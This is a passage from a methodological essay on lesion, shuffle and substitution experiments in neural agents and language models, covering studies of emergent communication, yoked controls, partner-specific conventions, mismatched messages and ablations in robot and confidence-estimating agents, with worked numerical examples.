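The shuffle gave each participant another participant's entire reward sequence in its original order, so the tenth choice was paired with the donor's tenth reward. The record of past choices did not change. Xie repeated this with 20 different assignments of donors and used the same assignments for every model. The generating program, the rule that had produced the choices, received the same altered histories.

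The measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the participant's choice, averaged over choices and given in nats. Higher values mean worse prediction, and guessing among four options scores 1.386. The table gives the results for the restless task at $w$ = 1, and its last column converts the scores back into typical probabilities.

| Predictor | Own rewards | Donor's rewards | Effect of the shuffle | Probability given to the real choice |
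|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating program | 0.356 | 2.423 | 2.067 | 70% → 9% |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.870 | 0.458 | 66% → 42% |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.586 | 0.194 | 68% → 56% |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.084 | 63% → 58% |

Before the shuffle, the networks predicted choices almost as well as the program that had made them. But the shuffle affected that program about 25 times as much as the Transformer. A researcher who lesioned only the Transformer might have concluded that rewards had little influence on the participants, even though rewards alone guided their choices. The pattern was the same in the spatial task at $w$ = 1, where the effect was 1.504 nats on the generating program, 0.715 on LLaMA, 0.429 on the GRU and 0.015 on the Transformer.

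The networks could do this because past choices carry information about past rewards. A participant who keeps choosing the third option has probably received high rewards from it. Even a LLaMA model that never saw rewards in training scored 0.475 on the restless task. Xie doesn't claim to know whether the networks infer the missing rewards or use some other regularity.

The generating program's large effect partly reflects how heavily the measure penalises confident mistakes. At $w$ = 1, the program gives its favourite option a probability of 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%, so a wrong favourite scores ln(0.925/0.025), or about 3.6 nats, worse than a right one. The scores therefore imply that the favourite matched the real choice about 92% of the time with the participant's own rewards and about 35% with a donor's. The 35% is still better than the 25% expected by chance, although the donor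 score of 2.423 is much worse than guessing.

Xie therefore also compares the changes in the choice probabilities themselves:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|v_p(a) - v_o(a)\right|\right]$$

Here $v_p(a)$ is how much the shuffle changes the model's probability for option $a$, and $v_o(a)$ is the corresponding change in the generating program. An error of zero means the two respond identically. On the restless task at $w$ = 1, a simple two-parameter learning rule predicted worse than all three networks, at 0.556 nats, but had the lowest response error, at 0.407 (GRU 0.501, LLaMA 0.539, Transformer 0.592). On the spatial task, LLaMA beat the simple rule at both prediction and response. A model that predicts accurately therefore may or may not respond faithfully to the shuffle.

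The simple rule may have had an advantage on the restless task because it updates its estimates the same way as the program that generated the choices. The ranking changed when Xie used neural networks to generate them. The LLaMA results also come from a single training run per condition.

The choice of replacement mattered here too. In a separate set of participants, replacing the rewards with donor rewards had an effect of 2.060 nats on the generating program, compared with 1.043 for a constant reward of 50, the middle of the scale. Deleting the rewards raised the Transformer's loss by 0.257 nats even at $w$ = 0, where they had played no part in the choices.

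A small effect shows that one fitted model changes little under one replacement. This is a finding about the agent under study if the model is that agent. If the model stands in for a person, or for an agent whose internals the researcher can't access, a separate check that the model and its target respond alike is needed before the finding applies to the target.

### Replay and closed loop

Xie's test is a replay. At each step the model predicts the participant's next choice from their recorded choices, and its prediction never becomes part of the history. In a closed loop, the agent acts on the shuffled signal, and its actions affect what happens to it next. Xie points out that the replay doesn't measure the effect of changing a live player's rewards, because that player would have made different choices along the way.

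A replay and a closed loop can give very different helping rates for the same finder. Suppose a hungry partner stays hungry until it eats, and the finder has three chances to feed it. With the odds from the ten-partner example, the finder passes food at each chance with probability 4/9. A replay scores each chance separately, so the helping rate is 44%. In a closed loop with a new donor at every step, the partner goes without food only if all three readings are low, which happens (5/9)³ = 17% of the time. The finder therefore feeds 83% of hungry partners, although it has no information about them. If one donor with an unchanging state supplies all three readings, the rate is 44% again.

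A closed loop also introduces a difference in feedback between the intact and shuffled conditions. Normally the partner's distress falls after the finder feeds it, which gives the finder a cue to stop. A donor's signal doesn't fall in response to feeding, so the finder may keep passing food to a partner that is already full. These extra passes reflect the loss of feedback, but the shuffle was meant to test whether the finder uses information about who is hungry. Analysing the finder's first decision in each episode separates the two effects, because the finder hasn't yet done anything that the signal could respond to.

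### The older warning about yoked controls

Psychologists ran into a similar problem with the yoked control, in which one animal's behaviour determines when an event such as a shock ends, and a second animal receives the same shocks at the same times whatever it does. Any later difference between the two groups is supposed to come from having control. A shuffle that replays a donor's whole sequence has the same structure.

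In 1964 the psychologist R. M. Church argued that chance differences between animals can produce a systematic difference between the groups. Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in chickens*, explains the argument with two kinds of animal, one sensitive to shock and one not. A sensitive animal that has control escapes quickly, so it never receives long shocks. A sensitive yoked animal gets the same shocks as its partner, so it receives long ones whenever its partner is insensitive. If half the animals are sensitive, this happens in a quarter of the pairs. Suppose only long shocks to sensitive animals do lasting harm. Then, even if animals are assigned to the groups at random, a quarter of the yoked group is harmed and none of the controlling group is, although both groups received the same shocks and a lack of control does no harm in itself.

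Church also argued that an animal's sensitivity to shock can vary over time. An animal with control can end a shock faster when it feels the shock more, but a yoked animal can't.

Job tested whether differences between animals could explain learned helplessness, the finding that animals exposed to shocks they can't escape are later slow to escape shocks they can. Nine chicks could end a shock by jumping onto a perch, and each was matched with two yoked chicks that received the same shocks. The next day, the yoked chicks failed to escape in 53% of trials, compared with 21% for the chicks that had been able to end the shocks and 3% for chicks that had received none. Job reasoned that if the pattern of shocks was responsible, two chicks yoked to the same partner should perform alike, but the correlation between their escape times was only 0.02.

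This is weak evidence against Church's bias. With nine pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.65 to 0.68. The bias predicts a correlation of only 1/3 if we assume two kinds of animal in equal numbers, because two chicks with the same partner can still differ in their own sensitivity. Job's better evidence is that 16 of the 18 yoked chicks showed the effect. The bias should have produced it in a quarter of them, or in half under a more generous version of the argument. Job concludes that differences between animals don't explain learned helplessness, but accepts Church's criticism of the design and acknowledges that the experiment didn't test the argument about changes within an animal.

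Software removes the first of Church's problems, because the donor's signal can come from another run of the same agent. The second remains for any agent whose internal state changes. Suppose the finder passes food more readily when it is full. In the intact condition, a full finder feeds its partner early, so long hunger signals rarely reach it. After a shuffle, a full finder can receive a long hunger signal from an episode in which the finder was starving, and it may pass far more food than it ever did in the intact condition. Total helping then rises, although the pathway carries the same readings overall. Choosing donor episodes in which the finder had a similar energy level would reduce this bias.

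## Does the agent respond to its own partner or to any partner?

A shuffled-partner lesion replaces the partner's signal with one from a donor. The donor's signal doesn't react to what the agent does, and it may also describe the wrong state or come from a partner the agent has never dealt with. If the agent then fails, it may have needed the right information, a partner that reacts, or its own partner in particular. Studies of interacting people and agents separate these explanations by varying what replaces the partner.

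### Live and recorded partners

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, asked how little contact people need to recognise another person. Two participants each used a computer mouse to move along a line in a shared virtual space. They felt a touch, which was either on or off, when they met the other participant, a fixed object or a mobile object.

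Participants could distinguish contact with the fixed object from contact with the other person or the mobile object. They also found ways of moving that favoured contacts in which each perceived the other. Auvray and colleagues conclude that participants recognised each other partly through their joint activity, not only by shapes or paths of movement.

A small example shows how joint activity could reveal a partner. Two agents move along a line at one unit per step. After a contact, each carries on for two steps and then turns back. If they meet at position 0, they are at 2 and −2 two steps later and back at 0 after four steps, so they keep meeting every four steps.

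If the partner is replaced with an object that moves in the same way but can't feel contact, the agent turns back after two steps while the object keeps going straight. They then travel in the same direction at the same speed, four units apart, and never meet again. The agent could tell the partner from the object by whether contact recurs, even though each touch feels the same.

A recording of the partner from the earlier exchange is harder to detect, because it includes the partner's turns. If the agent starts from the same state and nothing is random, it meets the recording at the same steps as it met the partner. The replay then works like a sham, and differs from a live partner only once the agent does something it didn't do before.

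Suppose the experimenter pushes the agent one unit to the right, one step after the first contact. The next contacts come at steps 4.5, 8.5 and 12.5 with a live partner, and at steps 4.5, 8 and 12 with the recording. The live partner senses the late contact and turns half a step later, so the later contacts shift too. The recording's timing doesn't change, so only the agent adjusts.

The agent makes as many contacts with the recording as with the live partner, so counting contacts alone would show no difference. The timing after the push does differ, because the recording repeats the partner's movements but doesn't react to the agent's. This lack of reaction could affect even an agent that has no attachment to any particular partner. A live stranger that followed the same turning rule would restore the original pattern.

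### Sending a message and being influenced by one

Researchers have often measured only one side of communication between agents. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's messages change its behaviour.

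In their experiments, two agents chose actions at the same time, and a payoff table gave each agent's reward for every combination of actions. Both agents could see both sets of rewards. Before acting, each sent the other one symbol from a small set. New rewards were drawn at random each round, so the agents couldn't settle on one action. They learned by trial and error over 250,000 games.

An agent's messages can carry information about its own next action even when they have no effect on its partner. Lowe and colleagues measured this information as speaker consistency, which was about 0.48 with four actions per agent, compared with 0.008 for random messages. They then trained new agents, replacing every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. Speaker consistency was just as high, although nothing an agent sent could affect the other.

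| Training | Speaker consistency (2, 4 and 8 actions) | Reward (2, 4 and 8 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20, 0.51, 0.54 | 1.43, 1.63, 1.12 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.20, 0.49, 0.60 | 1.42, 1.60, 1.13 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17, 0.43, 0.69 | 1.39, 1.65, 1.07 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03, 0.12, 0.02 | 1.41, 1.58, 1.12 |

The consistency came from the design of the network, in which the same layers fed both the action and the message. Training taught those layers to sort situations by the action the agent was about to take, so the messages followed the same sorting, even when the message output had random, untrained weights. With separate networks, the relationship between messages and actions largely disappeared, though a little remained in the games with four actions.

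The messages might still have helped the agent receiving them to predict its opponent's action, since they carried information about it. Lowe and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the opponent's action with and without the opponent's message. The message made no significant difference. The payoffs, which both agents could see, already contained the same information.

The opening section's warning about correlation applies here too, and the mistake is more tempting because the channel was built for communication.

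### Causal influence of communication

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. The experimenter stops a game just before the receiver acts, tries every possible message in turn and records how the receiver's action probabilities change. Everything else in the game stays as it was. Over $T$ test games,

$$\text{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p_t(m)\,p_t(a\mid m)\,\ln\frac{p_t(a\mid m)}{p_t(a)}$$

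Here $p_t(m)$ is the probability that the sender sends message $m$ in game $t$, $p_t(a\mid m)$ is the probability that the receiver takes action $a$ after receiving $m$, and $p_t(a)$ is the average of $p_t(a\mid m)$ over the messages, weighted by $p_t(m)$.

Take a finder that receives the message "hungry" or "fed", each with probability 0.5. It passes food with probability 0.9 after "hungry" and 0.1 after "fed", so its overall probability of passing is 0.5. The influence is

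$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

A finder that always followed the message would score ln 2, or about 0.69, while one that passed food half the time whatever message it received would score 0.

The measure compares messages within each game, which matters when the right response depends on the situation. Suppose "hungry" means passing food to the left in half the games and to the right in the other half. Across all games, the message is unrelated to the direction of the pass, so an older measure that pools games before comparing messages would give zero, while comparing messages within each game would show the influence.

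The formula can also miss the sender's influence, even when the receiver always obeys. If the sender always sends "hungry" in a given game, that message has a probability of 1 and the formula gives zero, although the receiver might have done the opposite after "fed". Giving every possible message the same weight avoids this, because the result then depends on how the receiver responds to each message and not on how often the sender sends it.

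The published scores don't quite follow the printed formula either. The formula's minimum is zero, but the scores' minimum is 1.386, 1.792 or 2.303, depending on the size of the game. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. A constant of this size would appear if the messages had equal weights and the calculation left out one factor of $p_t(m)$. Subtracting it leaves an average influence of 0.022 nats in the smallest games, 0.005 in the middle ones and about zero in the largest. The score was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3%, 97.9% and 99.9% of these games respectively.

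So the receivers rarely listened, though they sometimes did in the smallest games. If the 10.7% of games above the 2% line accounted for the whole average, the influence in those games would have been about 0.2 nats, more than half that of the finder in the example. The rewards in the table suggest that this occasional listening didn't help the agents.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues developed a variant of the measure at the same time and used it as a training reward, so that agents learned to influence one another. Lowe and colleagues report that those agents performed better in several multi-agent settings. But when training rewards influence, a high score is expected and doesn't by itself show that the messages are useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend combining several measures because agents or researchers may exploit any single one.

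Their version covers only the receiver's next action. For longer effects, they suggest sampling a few messages and following the receiver's behaviour for some time afterwards. Language-model agents need a similar method because an experimenter can't try every possible text. Instead, the experimenter can swap one message for another and count how many answers change.

### Why silence proves little

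Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on the simpler test of switching the channel off in a trained agent and seeing whether its reward falls, because of the out-of-distribution problem described earlier. Each message in their games is a list of numbers with a single 1 and the rest 0, so a list of all zeros matches no symbol from training and can make the receiver fail even if the messages were useless.

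Their own formal definition of listening is open to the same objection, because it compares the receiver's behaviour after a message with its behaviour after a list of zeros. An agent that simply malfunctions when the channel is empty would count as a listener. The causal influence measure avoids the problem by comparing real messages with one another. (Lowe and colleagues would rather compare agents trained with and without a channel, which a later section takes up.)

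A high causal influence shows that the receiver responds to the content of messages. It doesn't show that the sender's identity matters, because the experimenter changes only the message. A finder that responds to "hungry" from its own partner may respond the same way when any other agent sends it.

### Pairs that share no history

People who talk repeatedly come to respond to one partner differently from another. Two people who keep describing the same odd shape to each other soon shorten a long description to "the dinosaur". Psychologists call such an agreement a conceptual pact. It is specific to the pair, so a new partner wouldn't know it.

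Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether language-model agents form pacts. One player saw a board of 20 tangram shapes and described the highlighted target, and the other had to pick it out. They swapped roles after each correct guess. Wang and colleagues compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of recorded games.

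Two speakers who describe the same shape will share some words even if they have never met. To estimate how many, Wang and colleagues assembled 20 pseudo-pairs of agents and 21 of people. Each pseudo-pair combined rounds from two real pairs that had described the same shape at about the same stage of their games, so both speakers were familiar with the shape but had never interacted.

| Measure | Human pairs | Human pseudo-pairs | Agent pairs | Agent pseudo-pairs |
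|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3,288 | 204 | 905 | 238 |
| Groups of shared expressions | 503 | 11 | 3,081 | 527 |
| Groups per round | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

In human pairs, about one turn in five contained an expression that both speakers used. The odds of such a turn were 6.85 times higher in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs, with a published 95% interval of 6.51 to 7.20. That interval is too narrow, because with only 945 pseudo-pair turns it would have to run from at least about 6.0 to 7.8, even if every turn were independent. The effect is large enough that a corrected interval would still show higher odds in real pairs.

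Agents shared expressions with a partner they had never interacted with about as often as with their own. The average share of turns with a common expression was 98.2% in pseudo-pairs and 97.9% in real pairs.

Pseudo-pairs already scored 98.2% on this measure, so a shared history could have added less than two points. The agents averaged about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people, and a description that long will nearly always repeat something. The number of shared expressions has no such ceiling, and for agents it was higher in real pairs (3.4 groups per round) than in pseudo-pairs (2.2). Part of that gap may be because the real pairs played more rounds and had more chances to repeat each other. Wang and colleagues also found slightly more reuse in real agent pairs when they tracked reuse over time, and they describe the contribution of shared history as marginal.

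The length of the descriptions is better evidence that the agents formed no pacts. Between the first and second time a piece was the target, people cut their descriptions from 29.0 to 15.3 words, while the agents cut theirs only from 71.7 to 69.1. Nothing in the task rewarded brevity, but people shortened their descriptions without being told to.

The choice of donor also made a null result more likely, because every agent was a copy of the same model and all 45 pairs worked through the same series of boards. As with the nine distressed partners in the previous section, swapping in a donor that closely resembles the real partner can't show much about whether the agent responds to its own partner in particular. Pairing different models would be a stricter test, because their vocabularies would differ more at the start.

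Wang and colleagues call the pseudo-pair a diagnostic check, not a causal test, because they recombined finished transcripts and no agent received a message from the wrong partner. The comparison shows that shared words are poor evidence of a shared history, but it can't show what an agent would do if its history changed. To test that, an experimenter would have to replace the stored conversation with another pair's halfway through a game and see whether the guesser still picks the right shape.

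### A message about another question

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, gave a live agent the wrong message. A helper model read a multiple-choice question and wrote down relevant background knowledge without answering. A receiver model then answered the same question with that message in its prompt. The study mainly tested when a system can skip the message to save time, but it included a control in which the receiver got the message written for a different question.

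Li and colleagues ran this control on seven combinations of model pair and question set, using Qwen models with about half a billion to 8 billion parameters. The receiver gave exactly the same answers when rerun with nothing changed, so any changed answer was due to the message.

The mismatched message changed between 4.0% and 29.8% of the receiver's answers across the seven combinations, and the right message changed more in every one. This difference matters because Li and colleagues wanted to know how much an oracle could gain from messages. An oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks a correct answer if any version of the system produces one. Researchers often take a large oracle gain as a sign that different versions hold different knowledge.

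An oracle can gain accuracy even when the message contains no useful information. Suppose the receiver alone gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, and an irrelevant message changes 20 of its answers at random, 12 of them right and 8 wrong. About a third of the 8 wrong answers, or 2.7, become right by chance. The receiver's accuracy falls by 9.3 points, but the oracle keeps the 12 answers that were right before and gains 2.7 points. If the message had changed only 10 answers, the oracle would have gained 1.3 points. A control message that changes fewer answers therefore gives a smaller oracle gain even if message content is worthless.

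Li and colleagues corrected for this by sampling from the changed answers until the control changed as many answers as the real message did. They also drew on answers that changed when only the order of the options was different. This matched control reproduced a median of 74% of the oracle gain from real text messages and fell significantly short of that gain in five of the seven combinations. When Li and colleagues also matched how many of the changed answers had been right and how many had been wrong, the median rose to 84%, and the shortfall was significant in only two of six combinations.

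However, matching can remove a real effect of content from the comparison. If the question is about magnets, a receiver may change its answer less often after a message about volcanoes because it has read the message and ignored it. The matched control tests only whether, when an answer changes, the right message makes it more likely to change to the correct one. An experimenter who wants to know whether the receiver reads its messages should also report the unmatched change rates.

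The results look different when measured by plain accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the receiver in the smallest pair answered 110 of 299 correctly when it worked alone, 126 with the right message, and 130 with a message about another question. On OpenBookQA, another science set, the receiver answered 285 of 742 correctly alone and 346 with the right message. Li and colleagues report that the mismatched message was never more than 30 correct answers behind the right one, so the receiver must have answered at least 316 correctly with it. At least half of the improvement, 31 answers out of 61, therefore didn't require a message about the question being asked.

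Much of this small receiver's benefit seems to come from getting any message at all, as with the finder whose pathway only has to be active. The prompt with a message has a different layout from the prompt without one, and the layout alone may help a small model answer. If so, comparing a message with no message overstates the value of communication. Comparing the right message with a mismatched one is fairer because both prompts use the same layout.

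Both models also read the same question, so the helper had no private facts to pass on. In a variant with a larger pair of models, Li and colleagues gave the helper the science fact behind each question. On questions the system hadn't used before, the helper's messages raised accuracy by 8.1 points, compared with 3.9 without the fact. A mismatched message would be a more demanding test in that setting, because the receiver would lose access to a fact that only the helper was given.

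### What would show dependence on one partner?

None of these substitutions is enough alone, because each removes something different. The table gives the expected result for agents with four kinds of need. The newcomer in the last column is a live partner that is in the same state as the usual partner and has as much experience of the task, but has no experience with this agent.

| What the behaviour needs | Another partner's recording, in a random state | Own partner's recording, starting in the right state | Live newcomer in the same state |
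|---|---|---|---|
| Any normal signal | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The partner's current state | Fails | Survives until the recording is out of date | Survives |
| The partner's reactions | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| A history with this partner | Fails | Survives while no reaction is needed | Fails |

Three of the four agents fail with a random donor, so the usual shuffle can't identify an agent that depends on one particular partner, but a test with a live newcomer can. If the agent does as well with the newcomer as with its own partner, it was responding to something that any suitable partner can supply, such as hunger or a well-timed turn.

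A worse result with the newcomer still has an innocent explanation, which is that the newcomer may send less clear signals to everybody. The experimenter can check by crossing two pairs. Let $y_{ij}$ be the percentage of hungry episodes in which finder $i$ feeds partner $j$, where finder 1 has a history with partner 1 and finder 2 with partner 2. The advantage of being with one's own partner is

$$\Delta_{\text{pair}} = \frac{(y_{11} + y_{22}) - (y_{12} + y_{21})}{2}$$

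Suppose the finders score 90 and 85 with their own partners. After the swap, finder 1 scores 50 and finder 2 scores 55. The finders' average advantage with their own partners is (175 − 105)/2 = 35 points, and both scored lower after the swap. Each pair may have developed a private code. For example, partner 1 might signal hunger with a high number and partner 2 with a low one.

Suppose instead that both finders score 70 with partner 1 and 90 with partner 2, because partner 2 is easier to read. An experimenter who tested only finder 2 would see its score fall from 90 to 70 with a stranger and might report that it depends on its own partner. But finder 1's score rises from 70 to 90 with a stranger, so the own-partner advantage is (160 − 160)/2 = 0.

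## Can behaviour vanish although the pathway did not cause it?

Suppose a coupling-off lesion stops the finder from passing food, and the sham doesn't. The finder may have been using its partner's hunger to decide, but there are three other possible explanations. The lesion may have damaged the finder generally, so that it does everything badly. It may have removed something that many functions need, such as the finder's record of its own position. Or the finder may still choose to pass food but be unable to let go of it.

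In all these cases the lesion stopped the behaviour, but it would be wrong to conclude that the pathway carried information to the finder about when its partner needed food. Testing other abilities helps to distinguish between the explanations.

| Why passing stopped | Walks to a lamp on cue | Puts food down at the lamp | Scores PASS above EAT beside a hungry partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's hunger no longer reaches the decision | Yes | Yes | No |
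| General damage | Unreliably | Unreliably | Unreliably |
| The finder has lost track of its own position | No | No | Yes |
| The finder can't release food | Yes | No | Yes |

A matched random lesion mainly controls for general damage. It is less useful for the last two rows, because a random set of components is unlikely to include the ones that track the finder's position or open its grip.

### Three games on one microprocessor

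Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, lesioned a machine that engineers already understand. They used a detailed simulation of a 3,510-transistor processor from early home computers and Atari's game console. Its "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 (11%) stopped only one or two games.

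A transistor isn't dedicated to Donkey Kong just because disabling it stops only that game. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game.

With only three games, a general-purpose circuit can easily look specialised. Suppose 30% of all games need a circuit. The chance that exactly one of three games needs it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 44%. With 20 games, the chance of exactly one is below 1%.

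The experiment shows that when removing a component stops only one behaviour, we can't conclude that the component exists for that behaviour. It doesn't undermine lesions that test a specific hypothesis about a known signal, or the causal finding itself, since the game did need the transistor to start. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation.

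Lesions can also correctly identify a component's function but explain little about how it works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a fictional neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out the few with a specific display problem. These all have damaged video cards, so she concludes that the card is necessary for the display. She is right, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

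### What a dissociation rules out

If a lesion stops one behaviour and spares another, general damage is less likely but still possible, because the spared behaviour may be easier. Suppose passing food needs at least 80% of the finder's working memory and eating needs at least 40%. A lesion that leaves 60% will stop the passing and spare the eating, even though both use the same memory.

Reducing this memory could not produce the reverse pattern, because any loss large enough to stop the eating would also stop the passing. A double dissociation therefore rules out this explanation, but it doesn't prove that the two behaviours depend on separate modules (self-contained parts that each do one job).

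Suppose circuits A and B both contribute to two behaviours, passing and eating. Passing gets 3 points of support from A and 1 from B, while eating gets 1 from A and 3 from B. Each behaviour needs at least 2 points. Removing A stops passing and spares eating, and removing B does the opposite. An experimenter who recorded only success or failure would see a double dissociation, even though both circuits contribute to both behaviours. A continuous measure would reveal the overlap, because support for the spared behaviour falls from 4 points to 3.

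Two lesions of the same pathway can have opposite results. Suppose a finder passes food when its reading exceeds 0.4 and otherwise eats it. If the experimenter fixes the reading at 0, the finder always eats the food, and if the experimenter fixes it at 1, the finder always passes it.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged a simulated network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage in different places produced opposite patterns of difficulty with concrete and abstract words, although the network had no separate component for either. Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What Can We Infer from Double Dissociations?*, also question whether a double dissociation implies separate modules.

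### Tasks that need the component and tasks that do not

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, compared lesions across 16 simulated robot tasks. Each task depended on something the robot could no longer see, such as which container covered a cube or how often it had repeated a movement. The researchers added a memory layer to a trained controller without changing the controller. The layer kept several kinds of record, and the researchers removed one kind at a time, with 50 matched episodes per task. They specified in advance which tasks needed each kind.

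| Record removed | Tasks that need it | Change in success on those tasks (points) | Change on the remaining tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 2 | −68.0 | −3.4 |
| Progress count | 1 | −62.0 | −1.2 |
| Objects referred to in a demonstration | 3 | −44.7 | −0.9 |
| Which cover hides which object, tracked live | 2 | −53.0 | +0.9 |
| Which cover hides which object, from a demonstration | 2 | −28.0 | −2.1 |

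Removing the route record lowered success by an average of only 11.5 points across all 16 tasks. Mild general damage that lowered success on every task by 11.5 points would have given the same average. Looking at the tasks separately shows that about three quarters of the total loss came from the two that needed a route.

The route and count lesions also form a double dissociation. Removing the count lowered success on the counting task by 62 points but had no corresponding effect on the route tasks, even though the counter was active in 47% of route-task episodes. Removing the route record lowered success by an average of 68 points on the route tasks and by 12 points on the counting task. In this case, the two records are separate because the designers built them that way.

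The 12-point loss on the counting task may be chance. Removing the route record also lowered success by 16 points on a task in which the robot never formed one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the removal can't have caused this loss, and they compare single results of this size with the variation between runs. A difference over fifty episodes of one off-target task can therefore arise by chance, so the average over many such tasks is more reliable.

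Off-target tasks of this kind are a weak test of general damage, though, because the lesion has nothing to remove if the robot never forms a route record. Another lesion in the study gives a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues disabled two tools that track an object's identity, one by its appearance and the other by its movement. On four tasks where the controller later used the resulting record, successes fell from 147 to 49 out of 200. On four tasks where the tools ran but the controller never read the record, successes went from 154 to 157.

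Switching off working tools was therefore not enough to impair the robot. Nothing read the record on those four tasks, so we would expect little change. But the result rules out some side effects, such as a disturbance to the rest of the program when the tools stop. It also shows why a component's activity is poor evidence that it contributes to behaviour. On two other tasks, the memory layer wrote notes about a demonstration in 92% to 96% of episodes, but the controller never read them, and removing them made no difference on either task.

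### Confidence in a trained agent

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* reports a dissociation between making correct decisions and identifying which decisions are likely to be correct. Its author, Yin Jun Phua, built agents with components inspired by theories of consciousness but doesn't claim they are conscious.

In a small grid world, each agent saw a noisy cue, worked out which of two types it was and moved to one of two zones to answer. On half the trials it also gave a confidence value between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counted as a bet that its answer was right, and the bet gained a point if it was and lost one if it wasn't. A lower value counted as declining to bet.

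The agent stored information about the cue in a four-slot memory called the workspace. Its action output read the workspace directly. A separate component, the self-model, received a summary of the workspace, the agent's recurrent memory, its intended action and two measures of uncertainty. The confidence output read only the self-model.

The agents learned to act by imitating a program that knew the right answers. Phua trained the confidence output separately to predict whether the agent's own intended answer was correct.

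After training, Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros and left the route to action unchanged. Across 20 agents trained from different random seeds, average accuracy was 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without it. Phua scored confidence as the probability that an agent is more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without the self-model, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.50, a drop of 0.42 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.45).

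Much of this follows from the wiring. The action output bypasses the self-model, so removing the self-model shouldn't affect accuracy. The confidence output's only input is the self-model, so when that input is all zeros, it gives the same value on every trial (about 0.54 in these agents). Every comparison between trials is then a tie, and the score is exactly 0.50, as it was for all 20 agents. The wiring did not guarantee the intact agents' score of 0.92, because they had to learn to give lower confidence when they were likely to be wrong.

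Phua also replaced the self-model's signal with noise or permuted it, and the score again fell to about 0.50. Phua concludes that confidence depends on the signal's content and not merely on an active pathway. That is correct for these agents but was predictable, because the confidence output has no other input. If the replacement signal is unrelated to the current trial, the output can't distinguish correct trials from incorrect ones.

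These lesions show that the self-model was the only route to the confidence output, but not that accurate confidence requires a self-model. Phua compared the self-model with principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data by keeping the directions in which they vary most. The self-model predicted correctness better, but by only 5.1%. A more informative experiment would also let the confidence output read the workspace during training, then test whether the agent still came to depend on the self-model.

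The paper describes the result as a double dissociation, but one lesion with two measures gives only a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also need a second lesion that lowered accuracy but left confidence informative, so that the agent's confidence still indicated which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

Lesioning the workspace did not do this. With all four slots switched off and the self-model intact, the confidence score was 0.492, against 0.856 for intact agents averaged the same way. The intact average is lower than 0.92 partly because Phua assigned 0.50 to agents that made no errors, for which the score is undefined. The lesioned agents also more often declined to bet, on 13.6% of occasions instead of 4.4%.

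The self-model still worked, but it seems to have lost its input, because the workspace no longer held anything useful for it to monitor. An experimenter who ran only this lesion might have concluded that the workspace itself computes confidence. The score would also fall to chance if the lesion reduced the agent to guessing, because no internal signal can predict which random guesses will be right.

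Phua's second experiment used a different task, in which the agent had to remember two cues that only the workspace carried. The share of episodes with both cues reported correctly fell from 99.5% with four slots to 28.1% with two and zero with none. The design made failure with no slots nearly certain, but Phua had to run the agents to get the 28.1% figure for two slots.

In the third experiment, agents with a self-model tolerated much more noise in the workspace than agents without one. The first group's accuracy stayed above 75% at a noise level of 0.50, while the second group's fell to 75% at about 0.04. The first group remained robust after Phua switched off the self-model, so Phua attributes the robustness to the wider design and training of these agents rather than to the self-model.

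### Keeping the signal and disrupting the rest

An experimenter can also preserve the suspected signal and disrupt everything else. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* combines this test with the lesion described in the opening section, where randomising a few key dimensions of an injected state removed the head start it gave an agent. The agents had to find a goal in a 10 × 10 maze while seeing only the 3 × 3 area around them. As key dimensions, the researchers chose those that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agents' paths. When they kept those dimensions and randomised the rest, agents still typically settled on a route in about 50 steps, compared with about 250 without an injected state.

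General damage is a poor explanation for this pattern, because disrupting most of the state had little visible effect while disrupting a small part of it removed the whole advantage. The agents could also still express a solution, since they explored the maze and settled on a route even with the key dimensions randomised. This took them about as long as it would have without an injected state. We would expect this if the lesion had removed their knowledge of the route and left their other abilities intact.

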